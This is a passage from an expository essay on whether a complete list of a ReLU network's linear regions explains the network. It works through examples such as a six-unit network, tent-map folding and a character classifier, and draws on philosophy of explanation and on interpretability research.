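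For |x| at x = 3, the region x > 0 has no violation, so its formula gives 3 − ∞ × 0 = 3, where the construction counts ∞ × 0 as 0. The other region has a violation of 3, so its formula gives −3 − ∞ × 3, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output is 3, as it should be. (The construction has a small flaw on the boundaries themselves, where neither neighbour has a violation and both formulas survive. For |x| + 1 at x = 0 it gives 2 instead of 1.)

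Villani and Schoots show that the new network's width is at most the largest of 2n + k, 2n + p and 2pm, where n is the number of inputs, k the number of boundary conditions, p the number of regions and m the number of outputs. The last term comes from the third layer, which has two units per region for every output. The 30-unit character classifier from the previous section has over a hundred million regions and 15 outputs, so its shallow equivalent would have a layer of more than three billion units.

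The result is transparent in one sense, since anyone can say what each unit is for, but nearly every unit stores or selects a row of the list. The construction is also slow. Villani and Schoots timed their algorithm on networks with random weights. It took around 100 seconds on networks with about five or six units in each of the first two layers, and the time grew exponentially with the number of units.

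### What a complete list can settle

For a small network, a complete list makes it possible to prove things that no amount of testing could. Suppose that the six-unit network from the first section controls a machine and that an output of −1 or lower is dangerous. Only two rows of its region list allow such an output. In the wedge where y > x > 0, the output is −x, which is dangerous when x ≥ 1. In the wedge where 0 < y ≤ x, the output is −y, which is dangerous when y ≥ 1. The dangerous inputs are therefore exactly those where x and y are both at least 1. This proves that all the other inputs are safe, even though there are infinitely many of them.

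Engineers call this set of inputs a backward reachable set. A forward reachable set is the set of outputs that a given set of inputs can produce. Both are easy to compute within one region, because an affine map turns a polytope into another polytope, and a limit on the output becomes a linear inequality on the input. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, compute both kinds of set exactly by going through a ReLU network's regions. For control systems, they also compute regions of attraction, the starting states from which a system is certain to settle at its resting point. An earlier paper on the method, *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020), notes that once the regions are known, finding several backward reachable sets takes little more computation than finding one.

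Lists of regions can also show whether two networks compute the same function. Villani and Schoots propose sorting both lists into a standard order and comparing them. This can miss equivalent networks, because their algorithm lists activation patterns, and two networks can compute the same function with different patterns. A more reliable test is to lay one set of regions over the other and compare the two formulas wherever regions overlap. If the formulas agree on every overlap that has volume, the networks are equivalent on all inputs, not just those in a test set.

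Finally, a list of regions makes exact attributions possible. SHAP values, a common measure of how much each input contributed to an output, usually have to be estimated. Villani and Schoots show that inside a region, an input's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average value in that region. The result therefore depends heavily on which average is used. If a region has only one training row, the average over the training data is the row itself, so every contribution is zero. This would happen in at least 6,900 regions of Aletheia's credit list. The zeros would be exact, but a rejected applicant probably wanted a comparison with other applicants.

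### Does anyone need to read the list?

A defender of region lists can reply that length is no objection, because nobody has to read the list. People use databases with billions of entries by asking questions of them, and a program could search a region list in the same way. This is a good reply, and it covers many questions that matter:

- Can the output ever cross a given limit, and for which inputs?
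- Does a higher credit score ever raise the predicted risk of default?
- What is the smallest change to this application that would reverse the decision?
- Where do the old and new versions of a network disagree?

The second question, for example, only requires checking the sign of one coefficient in every region. Since the output never jumps, a coefficient that is never positive means that the predicted risk never rises with the score. (A partial list like Aletheia's would not be enough for this, because the exception might lie in a region without training data.)

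All of these questions are about conditions on the inputs and outputs, which someone has to state. That is easy for a loan decision, where the inputs are things like credit scores and payment records that people already understand and have expectations about, and for a controller whose inputs are positions and speeds. This is probably why so many of the convincing uses of region lists come from finance and control.

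Questions about images are harder to state. We can ask whether changing every pixel of a particular photograph by at most 1 percent could change the network's answer from "coat" to "pullover", because that condition consists of simple limits on pixels. But to ask whether the network ever mistakes a coat for a pullover, we would first have to define "coat" in terms of 784 brightness values, and if anyone could do that, there would have been little reason to train the network.

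The same limit applies even to a tiny list. A program could confirm almost instantly that the seven rows for the six-unit network agree with max(−y, min(0, −x)), but only after someone had thought of that formula, and none of the four questions above would have led them to it.

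## What would count as understanding the network?

Someone with a region list can work out the network's output for any input. Philosophers usually take understanding to require more than knowing such facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can know that it is raining and know very little else about rain, whereas the things people try to understand tend to be structured and interconnected. The rows of a region list are like the fact about rain, since a person can learn one without learning the others.

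"More than a stock of facts" is too vague a standard to test, but there are more definite ones, and a region list meets some of them much better than others. Two networks from earlier sections illustrate this difference. The six-unit network has a list of seven rows, while the character classifier, with 30 hidden units, is tiny by current standards but has a list of over a hundred million.

### Working through it by hand

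One strict standard for understanding a network is that a person can take an input and the network's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls such a model simulatable. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but says human capacity is so limited that people can only disagree about it by a few orders of magnitude.

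The six-unit network passes easily, since anyone can find the right row and apply its formula within seconds. Running the character classifier by hand takes 12,210 multiplications for one image, or about 34 hours at ten seconds each. Using the region list can take even longer. Even arranged as a decision tree, it requires up to 30 yes-or-no questions, each with a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and then 15 more such sums for the final formula. That is up to 35,280 multiplications, or about 98 hours.

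Lipton also distinguishes the work behind one prediction from the size of the whole model, because a huge decision tree may need only a few steps to reach an answer. The region list is far too large for a person to read. Reading a hundred million rows at one per second would take over three years, and nobody could read a row with thousands of numbers in a second. Lipton concludes that trees and rule lists are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

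Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that following one prediction shows little about the whole model. A program might have a single path that is easy to follow, such as one that immediately produces an error message, while the rest remains hard to understand. A region list is close to a record of every path, but Creel thinks that even being able to follow every path is not enough. Since there are infinitely many possible inputs, predicting a system's behaviour takes a model of how its parts work together, which separate paths do not provide.

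The point about infinity hardly applies to ReLU networks, because finitely many regions cover all the inputs. The point about parts is harder to answer, because a row contains the contributions of all the units already multiplied together.

A reader can misinterpret even a single row. A loan formula looks readable because its inputs are familiar, but Lipton warns that a linear model's weights depend on which other inputs the model has. For example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also accounts for old age and weak immune systems. Either coefficient correctly describes its model, but a reader who takes it as a fact about vaccines may be badly wrong.

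### Saying what would happen if things were different

Another standard comes from the philosophy of science. Woodward argues in *Explanation* that an explanation shows how an outcome depends on conditions that could have been different. The height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow because a taller pole would cast a longer one. The shadow's length does not explain the pole's height, because moving the light changes the shadow but not the pole.

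Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, discuss a formula that resembles one entry in a region-by-region description. It gives a plant's height as a constant times the water it gets, plus another constant times the fertiliser, plus an error term. They count this formula as explanatory because we can use it to predict how the height would change with more water, but they call such explanations "shallow and relatively unilluminating". The formula holds only within a limited range, and a theory of plant physiology would hold more widely.

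A complete region list has no such limit. For the six-unit network, the input (2, 5) gives −2. If x were 4, the output would be −4. If x were 6, it would be −5, because the input would be in a different region. A computer could look up the rows to answer every question of this kind about the character classifier too, and no other description could give more accurate answers.

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that early versions of Woodward's theory give no reason to prefer high-level explanations to fine-grained ones. If explanations are good because they answer what-if questions, a description that answers more of them should be better, even if it is unreadable. This is a problem for anyone who uses the what-if standard to argue that a list of regions doesn't provide understanding.

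One of Woodward's examples, however, supports the opposite conclusion. A mole of gas has about 6 × 10^23 molecules. Woodward argues that even if someone could trace all of them as the gas expanded, this would not explain the final pressure in the way we want, because almost any other arrangement would have led to the same pressure. An explanation has to identify which changes would matter and which would not.

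A region list is better than a record of molecules in this respect, since it covers inputs that never occurred. But to find every change to an image that would leave the classifier's decision the same, one would have to collect pieces of an enormous number of regions, and the result would be another enormous list.

Even a short region list also cannot answer questions about what would happen if the network itself changed. According to Hitchcock and Woodward, perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law of falling bodies assumes that the bodies are on Earth, whereas Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they also work on Mars. A region list assumes that the network's weights are fixed. Suppose that v₁, one of the second-layer units in the six-unit network, broke and always output 0. Anyone with the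 weights can work out that the network would then output −y everywhere. The list's seven rows are not enough to work this out, because they give only v₁'s state and not how much it adds to the output.

Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) adds to this standard the requirement that a person grasp the answers. Lawler's *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility* quotes its criterion that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences "without performing exact calculations".

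The seven rows meet de Regt's criterion because a reader can see from them that the output is positive only when y is negative, and that raising x never raises the output. Nobody can see from a hundred million rows how thicker pen strokes would change the classifier's answers. A computer could work out the effect for any particular image, but only by exact calculation, and the criterion requires recognizing consequences without it.

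Failing the test does not rule out intelligibility because, as Lawler notes, de Regt offers it as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. Lawler also thinks the ability is a sign of intelligibility, not what intelligibility consists in. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) holds that people find different theories intelligible at different times, so later researchers might learn to see things in region lists that nobody sees now.

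### A short description that a person can use

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, proposes that people understand something better when they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. One of the paper's examples is a student who memorised a long proof about a system of logic for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten even a trivial step. An experienced logician remembers the main idea and the rules of the system, and can rebuild the proof from those.

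Someone who has memorised a region list is slightly better off than the student. Suppose they forget the formula for the wedge where 0 < y ≤ x. The output of a ReLU network never jumps, so the missing formula must equal 0 along the x-axis and −x along the diagonal, and the only affine formula that does both is −y. But this uses a general fact about ReLU networks that is not in the list. The short formula max(−y, min(0, −x)) does much better by Wilkenfeld's standard, since all seven rows follow from it.

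Shortness alone can't be the standard for understanding, though, because the network's weights are already a very short version of its region list. For the character classifier, the list's formulas contain more than a trillion numbers. A program can regenerate those numbers from the weights, which compress them by a factor of almost a hundred million, but nobody finds the weights any clearer than the list.

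Wilkenfeld answers that the compressed information must be in a form a person's mind can unpack, and that someone who only knows which button starts a prediction program does not understand much. This rules out the weights, but it also makes understanding depend heavily on usability. Usability also matters in a case Wilkenfeld discusses from logic. One can build all of basic logic from a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". The resulting system is more economical than the usual one but much harder to understand.

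A description can also be short and easy to use and still explain little. Woodward observes that knowing an animal is a mammal lets us infer that it has a backbone and a heart, but does not tell us why it has them. Later, *Compressing Graphs* (2023) tries to combine the two ideas by requiring the content of understanding to be compressible and to have a connected structure.

A further difficulty is that even a short program can be hard to predict. Take a whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add one. Repeat until the result is 1. Starting from 26 this takes 10 steps, and from 28 it takes 18, but from 27 it takes 111 and climbs as high as 9,232. Anyone can apply the rule, but nobody would guess these step counts from reading it. Creel notes that for some computations, there may be no way to predict the output without completing the whole computation. For others,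 there may be no way to predict it at all, as the halting problem suggests, since no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and the learning process

If understanding requires a short, usable description, it matters whether trained networks have one. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that networks trained on difficult tasks do. They point out that a few screens of code are enough to build a network that recognises images or plays Go. After training, the builders have a complete description, since they have every weight and can compute any intermediate result. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog, or why it prefers one Go move to another.

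Lillicrap and Kording argue that the description is complete but not compact. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Go has 10^1600 reasonably probable games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each, and there is no known short way to judge a position. Knowledge that ruled out half of these games would still leave 5 × 10^1599. They add that the rules of good play are "heavy tailed", meaning that after any small number of them, the rest still carry a lot of information.

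They expect the same of networks that recognise everyday objects, because so much of what these networks must learn is particular facts. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children or clowns often hold them, but no general principle implies this. By 2019 researchers had shrunk networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to about 100,000 parameters. They could not readily shrink them much further, and people could not interpret the smaller networks either.

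Lillicrap and Kording also do not expect the analogy with gases to help. Temperature and pressure can summarize the behavior of countless gas molecules because the molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain, however, may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth.

The network's architecture, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting the weights fit on a few pages. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, we best understand trained networks through the way they learn, and they recommend that neuroscientists study how the brain learns to work rather than how it works. They leave open that someone may find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks briefly. They say a useful one would let people write a powerful network directly, without training.

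The argument is convincing about region lists, which are far longer than the weights that Lillicrap and Kording had in mind, but it is a weaker reason to expect that no better description exists. The three rules for tic-tac-toe describe how to play well, but a particular network might achieve unbeatable play in some convoluted way, so a simple task does not guarantee a simple network. A method can also be simple even when it involves many particulars. For example, a dictionary contains a huge number of unrelated facts, but the way it is organised is easy to learn.

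Knowing the recipe also doesn't answer the questions people usually ask about a trained network. The same training code can produce one network that separates boots from bags and another that separates coats from pullovers, so reading the code can't tell us which pixels matter to either. Lipton writes that the procedures in the recipe that adjust the weights are clearly powerful, but that "we do not understand how they work" and cannot guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem. Lillicrap and Kording's own distinction applies here, since someone can have the complete code for training without grasping what training does.

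Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, is more hopeful. Lindsay agrees that not every trained network is guaranteed to have a satisfying description, but thinks it reasonable to expect some description more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity values. This hope is modest, since the shrunken ImageNet networks already come close to fulfilling it and are no easier to interpret. Lindsay's reply therefore gives good reason to keep looking but little evidence that the search will succeed. Lindsay adds that if a thorough search failed, neuroscientists should treat the failure as a finding about their tools and goals.

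### Knowing the algorithm

According to Lindsay, many neuroscientists want an abstract set of steps by which a system turns its inputs into outputs. This corresponds to the middle of three levels at which the vision scientist David Marr thought one should understand any information-processing system. The top level covers what the system computes and why, the middle its representations and algorithm, and the bottom its hardware. In *Vision* (1982), Marr compares studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. He says one can't make sense of the feathers without aerodynamics.

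A region list specifies completely what the network computes, but this answers only half of the top-level question. Edelman, writing about Marr, stresses that this level also concerns purpose and utility. A region list leaves out the purpose, as the table for the x² network did.

A list of regions offers at best clues about the algorithm a network uses. For example, two networks could both output the largest of three positive numbers, a, b and c, but one compares a with b first and then compares the larger with c, while the other starts with b and c. If we merge regions with the same formula, both networks have the same three-row list, so we can't use it to tell which algorithm each one uses. The unmerged lists have four rows each, and they differ. The first network's list splits the inputs where c is largest into two regions, depending on whether a or b is larger, although this makes no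 difference to the output. A reader who knew what to look for could infer from this split that the network compares a with b first, but it is much less clear what to look for in a list of a hundred million regions.

Creel adapts Marr's levels to computer programs and distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out.
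- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

People can have any of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data from a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal it. A region list does not provide run transparency either, because it describes exact arithmetic rather than the rounding on an actual chip, and it doesn't record where the training data came from.

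Creel grants that someone with the weights of a smaller network could trace every unit's response to an image and predict the classification. But they still wouldn't know why the network succeeds or how much each unit contributes, so they would lack functional transparency. A complete region-by-region description extends the prediction to all images, but it doesn't explain the network's success or each unit's contribution.

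Creel credits LIME, the approximate method from the previous section, with some functional transparency. LIME can give a doctor a short reason for a flu diagnosis, such as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue", while a step-by-step record of the calculation would be useless to the doctor. Creel's verdict seems too generous in general. In the OpenBox tests on coats and pullovers, LIME's predictions were far from the network's, and a readable account that gets the outputs wrong is poor evidence of the algorithm the network follows.

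Some networks may have no underlying algorithm simpler than the network itself. Marr allowed for problems that a system solves through many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description" (quoted in *David Marr on two types of information-processing problems*). If a trained network is like this, no description of it, region-by-region or otherwise, can provide a simpler algorithm.

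### Seven rows and a hundred million

| Standard | Seven rows | Over a hundred million rows |
|---|---|---|
| Working out a prediction by hand | Met | Not met in any reasonable time |
| Answering what-if questions about inputs | Met | Met, with a computer |
| Answering what-if questions about a changed network | Not met | Not met |
| Seeing consequences without exact calculation | Met | Not met |
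| Having a short description that a person can use | Partly met | Not met |
| Knowing the algorithm | Clues only | Clues that nobody knows how to read |

Someone with the complete list and a computer already has an excellent explanation of the network's outputs by the early form of the what-if standard. Anyone who accepts only that standard should reject the claim that a person can have the list and lack understanding.

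By most of the other standards, the claim is true of the character classifier, but often only because its list is so long. A list of the same kind with only seven rows does well. But even in the smallest examples, the list doesn't describe a changed network or give the algorithm, so length doesn't cause those two gaps.

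## What does an exact list leave out?

To see what a region list leaves out, it helps to take a network whose algorithm fits in one sentence and compare that sentence with the list. One can build such a network from the tent map, a function on the interval from 0 to 1:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

For x up to 1/2, the second term is zero, so T(x) = 2x. For larger x, T(x) = 2x − 4x + 2 = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, like a tent.

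The same function describes folding. If you fold the right half of a paper strip of length 1 over the left half, then stretch the folded strip back to length 1, a point that started at x ends up at T(x). In *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, Telgarsky (2015) repeated this fold many times to prove that some small deep networks compute functions that shallow networks can't match unless they are enormous.

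### Twenty folds

One can work out the first few cases by hand. For example, an input x between 1/4 and 1/2 doubles to 2x, which is above 1/2, so the next fold turns it into 2 − 2(2x) = 2 − 4x.

| Inputs | After one fold | After two folds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 2x | 4x |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2x | 2 − 4x |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 2 − 2x | 4x − 2 |
| 3/4 to 1 | 2 − 2x | 4 − 4x |

A third fold splits every piece in two again and gives 8x, 2 − 8x, 8x − 2, 4 − 8x and so on up to 8 − 8x. After k folds, the function has 2^k pieces, each with slope 2^k or −2^k.

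Each fold takes one layer of two units. If t is the result of the folds so far, one unit outputs ReLU(t), which passes t along unchanged. The other, which we can call the folding unit, outputs ReLU(t − 1/2), so it switches on only when t is above 1/2. Twenty folds therefore take 40 hidden units. The network has 121 weights and biases, which take only five different values: 0, 1, 2, −4 and −1/2. Its region list has 1,048,576 rows, ignoring isolated points where some unit's total is exactly zero, and contains over three million numbers.

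The instruction "fold the interval in half and stretch it back, twenty times" determines every one of those rows. For the input 0.3, folding gives 0.6, then 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and so on, ending at 0.8. Someone using the list has to find row 314,572 (counting from zero), whose formula, 1,048,576x − 314,572, also gives 0.8. But anyone doing the folding can see that the output would be 0.8 after any even number of folds. The list covers only twenty folds, and twenty-one would require another list twice as long.

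### One number in the network, every row in the list

The million boundaries come from very few numbers. The folding unit in layer 11 switches when its input passes 1/2. After ten folds, that input passes 1/2 in 1,024 places, so a single bias of −1/2 sets 1,024 boundaries. The corresponding bias in the last layer sets 524,288. The list gives every boundary as a separate number and doesn't show which ones come from the same bias.

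This works because each layer starts from what the earlier layers have computed. Telgarsky's proof uses the fact that adding a function with k pieces to one with l pieces gives at most k + l pieces, while feeding one into the other can give k × l. A single hidden layer can only add, so it needs at least one unit for each of the 1,048,575 bends. Settling for an approximation doesn't help much. If the task is to say whether the folded value is above or below 1/2 at about a million evenly spaced points, Telgarsky's theorem shows that a network with two layers of up to 181 units each gets at least a sixth of the answers wrong.

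Reuse also means that a small change to the network can alter the whole list. Suppose the first layer's passing unit outputs ReLU(x/2) instead of ReLU(x), so that one weight changes from 1 to 1/2. The first fold then gives x up to the middle and 2 − 3x after it. In the version with three folds, the eight original rows become five:

| Inputs | Output after the change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 4x |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2 − 4x |
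| 1/2 to 7/12 | 12x − 6 |
| 7/12 to 2/3 | 8 − 12x |
| 2/3 to 1 | 0 |

None of these formulas was in the original list, where every slope was 8 or −8. With twenty folds, the same change leaves 524,289 rows, all of them new. As with the broken unit in the six-unit network, someone who has only the old list can't work out the new one.

The tent map is an extreme case because its weights are set precisely to produce as many pieces as possible. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar network, and most of the pieces disappeared. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) points out that a small enough change never reduces the number of regions, but when the pieces are a millionth of a unit wide, the change may have to be extremely small.

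### Questions that share their weights

Trained networks also share numbers between rows. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows how this works for the locally constant networks mentioned earlier, in which M units can represent a decision tree with 2^M endpoints. Each layer of these networks has one unit, which receives the original inputs and the outputs of all earlier units.

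One of the paper's small examples has two inputs, x and y. The tree first tests whether x − y + 1 is at least zero. If it is, the tree next tests whether −3y + 8 is at least zero. Otherwise, it tests whether −4x + y + 4 is. Both follow-up tests come from the network's only follow-up unit, whose total is −4x + y + 4 + 4 ReLU(x − y + 1). The two expressions look unrelated in the tree, but subtracting −4x + y + 4 from −3y + 8 gives 4x − 4y + 4, which is four times the expression in the first test.

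Lee and Jaakkola prove that the same thing happens at any depth. If one earlier answer changes, the weights in a later question change by a multiple of the weights in that earlier question. The questions in the tree are therefore far from independent, and a network with M units can't reproduce every tree of depth M. In their experiments, the trees were up to 12 questions deep, and each molecule had 2,048 yes-or-no properties as inputs. A full tree of that depth has 4,095 questions containing about 8.4 million numbers, while the network's 12 units are defined by fewer than 25,000.

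Sharing weights probably explains part of why these networks work on new data. On 41,127 molecules screened for activity against HIV, they reached a test AUC of 0.728, against 0.636 for the best of three methods that train trees directly. The training procedures also differed, so sharing may not explain the whole gap. But one of the rival methods fitted the training data about as well and still did much worse on new molecules, which suggests that the difference isn't just better fitting. The written-out tree contains thousands of questions, many of which no training molecule ever reached. A person who had only that tree would see no reason to trust the answers there, because it doesn't show that those questions share weights with the ones training molecules did reach.

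An approximate decision tree is not, in general, much smaller than an exact one. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) constructs a function of one input that a network of 93 units can compute with only five different parameter values. Every decision tree with up to 134 million nodes differs from that function by at least 1/64 on average.

### Boundaries that mean nothing for the task

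Even a reader who could take in all the rows would have trouble interpreting them, because region boundaries lie where units switch, and the network's answer may not change there. Suppose the twenty-fold network is a classifier that answers "yes" when its output is at least 1/2. On every piece the output runs from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so the answer changes exactly in the middle of each piece and at none of the million boundaries.

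In *On polytopes*, Vaintrob argues that region boundaries are mostly accidental, even for very simple functions. A program that can only draw straight lines could approximate y = sin(x) from 0 to π by computing the sine at randomly chosen x-values and joining the points. Someone who studied the lengths of the segments to learn about the sine would "mostly be looking at noise". Vaintrob thinks trained ReLU networks behave like this, with extra randomness from where the training points happen to fall, although averages over many segments do carry some information.

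A straight line joining two points on the sine curve that are h apart along x stays within h²/8 of the curve. If no segment is wider than 0.4, the drawing is therefore never off by more than 0.02. Ten segments have an average width of 0.31, which leaves plenty of room to move the breakpoints. Two drawings could therefore both be this accurate without having a single row in common.

Aytekin's network, trained to approximate x², has a boundary at 0.32, where nothing special happens to x². This suggests that boundaries can be arbitrary, but it is only one small network, and not all boundaries are arbitrary. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) describes four "optimal" regions for a full sine wave, with boundaries at its peak, its trough and the zero crossing between them. The peak and trough are meaningful places. But if the four lines have to join up, as they do in a ReLU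 network, the best fit has the same slope on both sides of the zero crossing, so nothing changes at that boundary.

Large image classifiers seem to have many boundaries where the formula changes very little. In *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022) trained networks of increasing width on small photographs, a fifth of which had wrong labels. They followed straight paths through the inputs and measured how many regions each path crossed and how far the output strayed from a straight line. Wider networks always had more regions, but beyond a certain width their outputs became straighter. The researchers explain this by proposing that several neighbouring regions can have almost the same formula.

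Accidental boundaries can still be useful. An engineer who needs to find the largest error of a sine approximation has to know where its breakpoints are, accidental or not. We can also learn a lot about the network from its accidental boundaries, even if we learn nothing about the sine.

### Getting the weights back

Rolnick and Kording prove in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that one can often recover a network's weights from its region boundaries. This is a serious objection to the argument so far, because a list that determines the weights also determines how the rows share them.

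Only the boundaries of first-layer units never bend, so one can pick them out and read the weights off their equations. Boundaries of later units bend where they cross earlier ones, and the size of the bend gives the weight between the two units. Suppose a second-layer unit has the total ReLU(y) + 0.5 ReLU(x) − 1. Its boundary is y = 1 to the left of x = 0 and y = 1 − 0.5x just to the right. The slope drops by 0.5, which is the weight on ReLU(x).

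An exact list always leaves two ambiguities about the network's weights, and neither matters much. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output, and neither does reordering the units in a layer. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts n free scale factors and n! possible orders for a layer of n units, so a layer of 16 units has about 21 trillion equivalent orders.

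Rolnick and Kording recovered network weights without the list. Their program chose inputs, measured the outputs, located the boundaries between regions from changes in slope, and used those boundaries to infer the weights. It recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, including some trained on handwritten digits, with extremely small errors. In two-layer networks, it also recovered all but a small fraction of the second layer's weights.

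So for many networks the list does contain the weights, but a reader needs a further procedure to extract them. The number 8,051 likewise determines its two prime factors, but few people can see at a glance that they are 83 and 97. Whether a reader can use the information in the list therefore depends partly on the reader's methods, which Rolnick and Kording have improved. But their program returns a set of weights, and a reader who couldn't make sense of the original network's weights won't make sense of a recovered copy either.

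### One list, several networks

The recovery theorem also requires the boundaries of each pair of connected units to cross somewhere. In a network with one input, boundaries are isolated points, which generally don't coincide. The tent-map network fails this condition because its first folding unit switches at 1/2 and the next at 1/4 and 3/4.

A very different network in fact has the same boundaries and formulas. It has a single hidden layer with 1,048,576 units, each of which starts one row of the list. Removing its last unit changes only the last row. Removing the first folding unit from the 40-unit network replaces the whole right half of the list, 524,288 rows, with a single row of zeros. A reader who has only the boundaries and formulas can't tell which of these networks they came from. (A list that also recorded activation patterns would give it away, with 40 digits per row in one case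 and over a million in the other.)

Sometimes even the activation patterns are not enough to determine the weights. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) studies changes to the weights, beyond reordering and rescaling, that leave the network's function the same. One source of such changes is a pair of connected units that are never on at the same time. In the six-unit network, v₁ is off whenever u₃ is on, so the weight between them has no effect. Changing it from −1 to −7 would leave all seven rows the same, including their activation patterns. The paper's experiments on networks with random weights suggest that this freedom becomes more common as networks get deeper and less common as the layers and the input get wider together. Recovering the weights should therefore work best for wide, shallow networks.

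Leaving out a weight that has no effect on any output loses nothing as long as the network stays as it is. But the weight might start to matter if somebody retrained or damaged the units around it, and nobody could tell that from the list.

### Could a reader spot the pattern?

The tent-map list follows a simple pattern. Its slopes alternate in sign, its boundaries are evenly spaced, and its constants go 0, 2, −2, 4, −4, 6 and so on. Anyone who read a dozen rows would guess the rest, and could replace the list with "a zigzag of 1,048,576 equal stretches between 0 and 1". That describes the function as briefly as the folding rule does, but it doesn't explain how 40 units produce it.

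The regularity is much harder to see if the fold is off-centre. Suppose each step folds the strip at 0.4 instead of 0.5 and stretches both parts to full length. The slope is then 2.5 before the fold and −5/3 after it. Two folds give pieces of width 0.16, 0.24, 0.36 and 0.24. Twenty folds again give 1,048,576 pieces, but with 21 degrees of steepness, and the widest pieces are over 3,000 times as wide as the narrowest. The rule is hardly longer than before ("fold at 0.4, twenty times"), and the network still has 40 units. A patient reader might notice that every width is a product of 0.4s and 0.6s, but that would take much more than a glance at a dozen rows. With more inputs, the regions wouldn't even have a natural order in which to look for a pattern.

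Some lists have no pattern to find. If a coin toss decides whether each of a zigzag's million turning points is high or low, no description of the zigzag is likely to be much shorter than a record of the tosses, so a list of its pieces leaves out no simpler rule. Telgarsky proves a related result for networks. If about 6.3 million points are given random yes-or-no labels, then almost certainly no choice of the tent-map network's 121 weights and biases would get more than three quarters of them right. Functions that a small network can compute are rare exceptions, and only exceptions like these can have both a long list of pieces and a short rule that describes the same function.

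A region list can sometimes show how a network works, because some lists have obvious patterns and others determine the weights. But a list can be complete and correct in every row without making the shared weights, the reuse of earlier results or the boundaries that matter for the task apparent to its reader, even when the network's structure can be described in one sentence.

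## Is a complete lookup table an explanation?

A lookup table gives an output for every input, with no formulas and no rule that connects the rows. It is the extreme case of a description that is complete but shows no structure. If such a table explains nothing, a region list might explain nothing for the same reason, depending on how similar the two are.

The 30-unit character classifier reads images of 28 by 28 pixels. If each pixel has one of 256 grey levels, there are 256^784 possible images, or about 10^1888, and the lookup table needs a row for each. The region list has fewer than a billion rows, so each one replaces, on average, at least 10^1879 rows of the table.

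Each row of the region list also has a coefficient for every pixel, which directly gives the effect of making that pixel slightly brighter, as long as the image stays in the region. In a table that lists outputs image by image, a reader has to look up a second image to find that effect, and nothing links the two rows.

The comparison with a lookup table holds better for the relations between rows, which both lists leave the reader to work out. A region list becomes more like a lookup table as its regions hold fewer inputs. In Aletheia's credit list, for example, most regions held a single applicant. A network with no hidden units has only one region, so its region list is one formula, while its lookup table for images still has 10^1888 rows. An objection to lookup tables therefore applies to some region lists much more than to others.

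### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known lookup table in philosophy comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which at least one party's remarks make sense. A machine stores the list. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, types out the fourth sentence from one of them, and so on.

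This machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers thought of all the clever replies, but the deeper reason is that the machine only searches a list. A machine with the same list that came about by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

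*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. No similar argument can distinguish a network from its exact table, because their outputs are the same by definition.

Block's argument is about intelligence, not explanation, so only part of it applies here. The verdict on the toaster is about a machine that uses a table, and it doesn't follow that a person who reads one understands nothing. But the point about process does apply. The character classifier's table would be equally correct for a machine that stores 10^1888 answers and searches them, so it doesn't show how the classifier gets its answers. A list of regions with their activation patterns is a little better, because it records which units are on.

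### Does it matter that nobody could build the table?

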